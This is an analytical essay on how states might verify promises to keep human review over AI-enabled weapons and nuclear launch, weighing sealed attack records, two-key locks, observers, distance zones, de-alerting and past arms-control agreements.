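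*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assessed several possible kinds of AI agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concluded that states could learn to verify rules on data-centre computing with about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, it rated verification "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

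### How good does the checking have to be?

Checking doesn't have to catch every violation. Let G be what a state gains by secretly dropping its checkpoints, q the chance that its rival finds out, and L what the state loses if that happens. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

G ≤ q × L.

In the checkpoint game with d at 0.5, a state that cheats for two years gains 1. If its rival detects the cheating and drops its own checkpoints for four years, the cheat loses 4. The chance of detection therefore has to be at least 25 percent for the expected loss to be at least as large as the gain. Gubrud and Altmann describe the same condition in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, writing that no state should find that uncertain military benefits outweigh the risks of breaking the rules.

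Repeated cheating is easier to catch than a single violation. Suppose inspectors examine a random 3 percent of a state's attacks. A state that breaks the rule once has a 3 percent chance of being caught, but if it breaks the rule ten times, the chance rises to about 26 percent. To have a 25 percent chance of catching a single violation, inspectors would have to examine a quarter of all attacks.

Detection deters little without a penalty. The League of Nations was certain that Italy had broken its promise, but its members never stopped selling Italy oil. Penalties also matter less in a major war, because there is more to gain by cheating. If dropping the checkpoints for one hour would win a war worth 50 to a government, a penalty of 4 won't deter it, even if inspectors are sure to find out. Verification can therefore discourage steady cheating in peacetime or in a long, limited conflict, but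 it can do little to prevent a surprise attack that a government expects to be decisive.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after each attack whether a person had ordered it, instead of trying to inspect the weapon's software in advance. If an operator sent a drone against a truck, for example, the control console would record the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The operator's country would keep the recording.

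A device attached to the console then calculates a *hash*, a short code derived from the recording. Changing a single bit of the recording would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public. It stores the hash with the time of the order and sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which logs when the weapon fires, because the order has to come before the shot.

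Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hash codes of attack recordings during regular visits. Months later, they can ask for a recording, at random or because something looked wrong, and calculate its hash again. If the two hashes match, the country has not altered the recording since the attack. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. He expects the equipment to add little to the price of the weapons, since armed forces already record their remote attacks.

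As designed, the scheme shows that a person gave an order, but not that the person thought about it. The *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) by Article 36, a British campaign group, gives the example of someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on. Gubrud and Altmann's main record covers only the moments around the choice of target and the order to fire. For inspectors to check for deliberation, the record would have to begin when the software first proposed the target and list the sources the reviewer opened. They could then see whether the review took 20 seconds or ten minutes. Even then, a reviewer could let ten minutes pass without considering the strike and then approve it.

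The scheme would also have to cover strikes that don't use drones. In a strike like the one on Minab, software helps staff prepare a target for an ordinary missile, so the relevant record is the approval log at headquarters, which the same method could seal.

A state can cheat by faking the recording. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed, but the original could be fake, since software can now generate convincing video. A machine could choose the target, then generate a fake operator and a fake order a second before firing. Gubrud and Altmann propose giving the operator and commander physical keys that the weapon needs to work, but a cheating army could leave the keys in the console.

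Missing records offer an easier way to cheat. Suppose jamming and crashes destroy the records of 100 out of 1,000 attacks. A state that cheats in 30 others could erase those records too and report 130 records lost. Inspectors would not know that 130 was too many, because jamming varies from week to week and there would be no known normal rate. Unregistered weapons leave no record. To find them, the treaty organisation could ask the other side when and where it was attacked, then look for attacks without a matching code.

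A thief who stole the stored codes would learn how many attacks a force made and when, because each code comes with a time. So Gubrud and Altmann aren't quite right that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish". Opening the recordings is the larger risk, because they show what a country's sensors can see. Harack and colleagues explain that the side being checked therefore wants a long delay before anyone opens them, while the other side wants a short one.

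Newer work on AI agreements may reduce that conflict. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes computers that take data only one side can see, run code on it that both sides have inspected, and release only the result. Run on sealed approval logs, such code could show, for example, that 96 percent of reviews took more than five minutes and reveal nothing else. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated the general method with the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. But Harack warns that current versions might not withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them. He suggests a jointly monitored data centre in a neutral country, though building one secure enough would take years.

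### Two keys and a time lock

A state could build weapons that won't fire unless people take part, instead of recording whether they did. Nuclear forces have long used permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a warhead without a code. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that the easiest agreements may be ones to share a modern equivalent, meaning technology that makes a rival's weapons safer but no more effective. He admits that nobody knows yet how this would work for AI.

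A lock could require two officers to turn keys in different places. It could also include a delay, like a bank safe that opens 20 minutes after someone enters the code. A delay is the closest hardware could come to enforcing a minimum review, since the state couldn't shorten it without tampering with the lock, but it wouldn't show how the officers used the time.

Locks can also disable a force at the wrong moment. If an attack leaves each officer with a 10 percent chance of being out of reach, a lock that needs both of two officers will work 81 percent of the time, and one that needs any two of three will work 97 percent. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem with shared digital keys that unlock AI chips, where an enemy needs to destroy only one key if every key is necessary.

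*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a software version of the two-person rule. For some kinds of engagement, each designated officer would have a separately run legal check, and a weapon could use force only if every check allowed it. A chip on the drone would enforce the result. But the officers would set the rules beforehand, and the checks would then apply the officers' judgement "at the speed of the system". Two checks could agree within milliseconds. The rule would protect against one careless or disloyal officer but give nobody time to reconsider.

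A rival would have to inspect the locks to believe in them, and the inspection might show it how to jam them. It also couldn't be sure that the other side had no unlocked weapons in storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on civilian AI, assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. States trying to defeat a lock on a weapon would have at least that much to spend.

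### Observers and distance

States could also invite observers to watch how a headquarters approves strikes, read the manuals, question officers and see whether anyone ever refuses a target. On a short visit, however, observers would see only what the host wanted them to see, because any headquarters can stage a careful review.

Military exercises are hard to fake. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. Fighting without human checkpoints probably also takes extensive practice that would be difficult to hide. An army can switch the checkpoints off in moments, but staff who have never practised without them are likely to perform badly. Observers who see only exercises with human review therefore have some evidence that the army plans to keep it. The Vienna Document already provides for observing military exercises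 and inspecting bases in Europe.

Human observers remember what they see, including how long a review takes and how an enemy might exploit it. China may be especially reluctant to admit them. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, reports that Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger side, and that China wants trust to come before inspections. American officials usually hope inspections will create trust. Even agreed inspection rights can go unused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever used the "challenge inspections" allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

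Keeping weapons at a distance can create a delay that outsiders can measure. If armed drone boats have to stay 100 kilometres from a rival's coast and travel at 70 kilometres an hour, they need nearly an hour and a half to reach it. The rival can see the boats leave the agreed area and can call their owner, without knowing anything about the boats' software. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the same distance in under six minutes, so the zone would have to be much larger to be useful against ships that carry missiles.

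According to CNAS, outsiders can usually check an uncrewed vehicle's position, speed, markings and routine behaviour, and sometimes whether it carries weapons. They can't readily check whether a person is controlling it, what it will do if attacked, or how many vehicles are in an area. Limits on zones or classes of weapon are therefore easier to verify than rules about human control. Zones are hard to agree on, though, because clashes are often most likely in places that both countries claim.

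| Method | What it can show | What it gives away | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Someone at a console gave the order, and when | The times of attacks, and more if inspectors open a recording | Fake or missing recordings, unregistered weapons |
| Two keys or a time lock | The weapon needs two people, or a minimum wait | Perhaps how to block the weapon | Unlocked weapons in storage |
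| Observers | Staff know and practise a review | How the headquarters works | Staged visits |
| Zones | Weapons keep their distance | Roughly where forces operate | Small drones slip in, missiles cross quickly |

### What earlier agreements achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It needed no inspectors because neither government gave up a weapon, and either could tell at once if the other didn't answer. That makes a hotline easy to agree on, but it works only if both sides want to talk. According to CNAS, China seems to treat military contact as a reward for friendlier American behaviour, so the contact can stop when relations are at their worst.

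The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships, gave them ways to signal what they were doing and set up regular meetings between the two sides. Captains could see violations for themselves. Incidents became less frequent and less serious, but Soviet ships still shouldered American ones in the 1980s. The United States and China made similar agreements in 1998 and 2014, and close encounters have continued. The success of these agreements seems to depend on whether both governments want fewer incidents, and a navy that uses close passes to assert a claim to the water has a reason to continue them.

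An agreement that fails to prevent a clash can still limit it. Chinese and Indian troops fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements meant to keep the peace. They mostly used fists and clubs, in line with earlier commitments not to use firearms, and CNAS thinks this may have kept the death toll down.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the launch area and the planned impact area. Each side could check the notices with its own satellites. When Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear warheads in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices. Sending them takes almost no effort and helps both sides avoid false alarms, so governments have little reason to stop. But a notice has to reach the people watching for launches, and Norway's notice of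 a 1995 rocket launch apparently didn't.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means making nuclear missiles slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately or putting heavy covers over the silos. It creates a delay that no leader can skip, because reversing these steps takes hours or days. Without waiting for a treaty, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert in September 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev stood down Soviet bombers and around 500 missiles about a week later.

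In 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. The agreement was a friendly gesture, but it gave nobody much more time in a crisis because it changed a software setting rather than adding a physical delay. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could check whether the other had removed them.

The main objection to de-alerting is that a crisis could start a race to put the missiles back on alert. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to do this, and one starts six hours before the other notices. For six hours, the first can launch its silo missiles and its rival can't. Attacking first then looks safer, so F, the loss from striking first in Schelling's model, might fall from 40 to 15. If the loss from being struck first is 100, the first country would prefer to attack once it thought the chance of being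 attacked was above 15 percent, rather than 40 percent. Its rival can foresee this and will want to start re-alerting earlier. Russia's mobilisation in 1914 alarmed Germany for much the same reason.

The race matters much less if both countries keep enough missiles on submarines at sea, ready to launch. The rival could still retaliate during those six hours, so F would barely fall. De-alerting therefore suits the silo missiles of countries with secure submarines. Silo missiles are also the ones that countries feel most pressure to launch on warning. For a country whose only missiles are in silos, building missiles that can survive an attack should come before de-alerting.

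### Rules for autonomous incidents

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then hit it. Shugart (2024) notes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the pilot's behaviour would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Several writers want to close gaps like this with an Autonomous Incidents Agreement.

Horowitz and Paul Scharre (CNAS, 2021) describe an agreement in which countries would set rules for how their uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a line for discussing incidents as they happen. The vehicles might carry lights or radio signals showing how autonomous they are. The rules would govern outward behaviour, so a rival could observe whether a drone obeyed them without seeing its code.

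One suggestion is that autonomous vehicles should fire only if someone fires on them. If every country followed this rule, no exchange of fire should begin unless a system malfunctioned or misread what it detected. Countries would have to agree on whether jamming or a targeting radar counts as an attack, because otherwise each of two fleets could follow the rule as it understood it and still end up fighting the other.

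Militaries tend to break rules when obeying them would get their own people killed. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare restricted how warships could attack merchant shipping. Submarines had to surface to follow it, which exposed them to attack, so their commanders had a strong reason to ignore it. Militaries would probably also ignore a rule that made autonomous drones wait for approval while an enemy jammed their radio link.

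CNAS's 2024 study recommends that the United States first announce rules for its own uncrewed systems, together with allies if possible, then add modest measures to existing agreements with China before trying to negotiate anything more comprehensive. Either side could suspend any of the rules except a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. The right to suspend them makes the rules easier to sign but less useful in a crisis, when CNAS accepts that governments may set them aside. Requiring a day's notice of any suspension would help, although a government that received such notice would reasonably expect trouble.

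Altmann suggests that sealed records could support such an agreement before any treaty exists, with a trusted third party holding the codes. If a drone sank a patrol boat, the drone's owner could open the recording within hours to show what had happened. But a record is much better evidence that someone gave an order than that nobody did. A government could order the attack outside the system, then produce a record without an order and call the attack a malfunction. An apology and compensation might do more than the record to persuade the other side.

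The idea has had little detailed work. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to CNAS. One participant believed that people had spent more hours working on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before it.

### Which promise suits which decision?

A promise to deliberate needs no verification when each side gains from waiting whatever the other does. For example, a government planning a strike on a building loses almost nothing by keeping its review, even if its rival has dropped its own, so it can make the promise alone. It should put the promise into law and make it specific, for example by setting a minimum standard of evidence for every target prepared in advance. Changing a law takes time and usually happens in public, so rivals would get some warning if the government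 abandoned the promise.

Nuclear launch belongs in the same group for countries whose forces would survive an attack. An article in War on the Rocks proposed a joint declaration on human control by the five major nuclear powers. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating on such a pledge would do the other signatories little harm, because most states would sign only if they already planned to keep people in control. The pledge would be more useful if it also covered the steps that inform a decision, as the American, British and French paper of 2022 does.

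A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may refuse to sign a promise to deliberate, and making it feel safer may achieve more than pressing it to sign.

Reciprocal statements suit decisions where each side wants to keep its checkpoints if the other does, which is the checkpoint game with d between 1 and 2. Peacetime patrols by armed drones probably fit this case, since a clash would hurt both countries and neither gains much from firing a few seconds sooner. But a state planning to drop its checkpoints would still like its rival to keep them, so it would make the same reassuring statement as an honest state. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. The statements therefore need to include things each side can see, such as distances, notices of deployment and invitations to exercises. For these decisions, inspectors don't have to catch every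 violation, because neither side wants to cheat once it trusts the other.

A promise to deliberate is much harder to make credible for strikes on mobile launchers during a war. Each side gains by deciding faster even if the other keeps its reviews, so only a verified treaty could get both to keep them. Sealed records are the most promising way to verify one, but inspectors would open them months later, when the war might be over. For now, a state that wants careful reviews of these strikes will have to keep them for its own reasons, such as avoiding the deaths of civilians or its own soldiers.

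In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) draws on the history of nuclear inspections to recommend building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. He was writing mainly about AI development, but the advice fits weapons too. Two armed forces could begin by sealing records of drone attacks on practice targets during exercises. They would learn how often records go missing and how much sensitive information a recording reveals before either had to rely on the system in a war.

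A promise to wait should not cover close-in defence. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt guns and interceptors that protect people from incoming missiles, but they add a useful condition. If there is time for a person to decide, the system should hold its fire until the last safe moment and only then shoot by itself.
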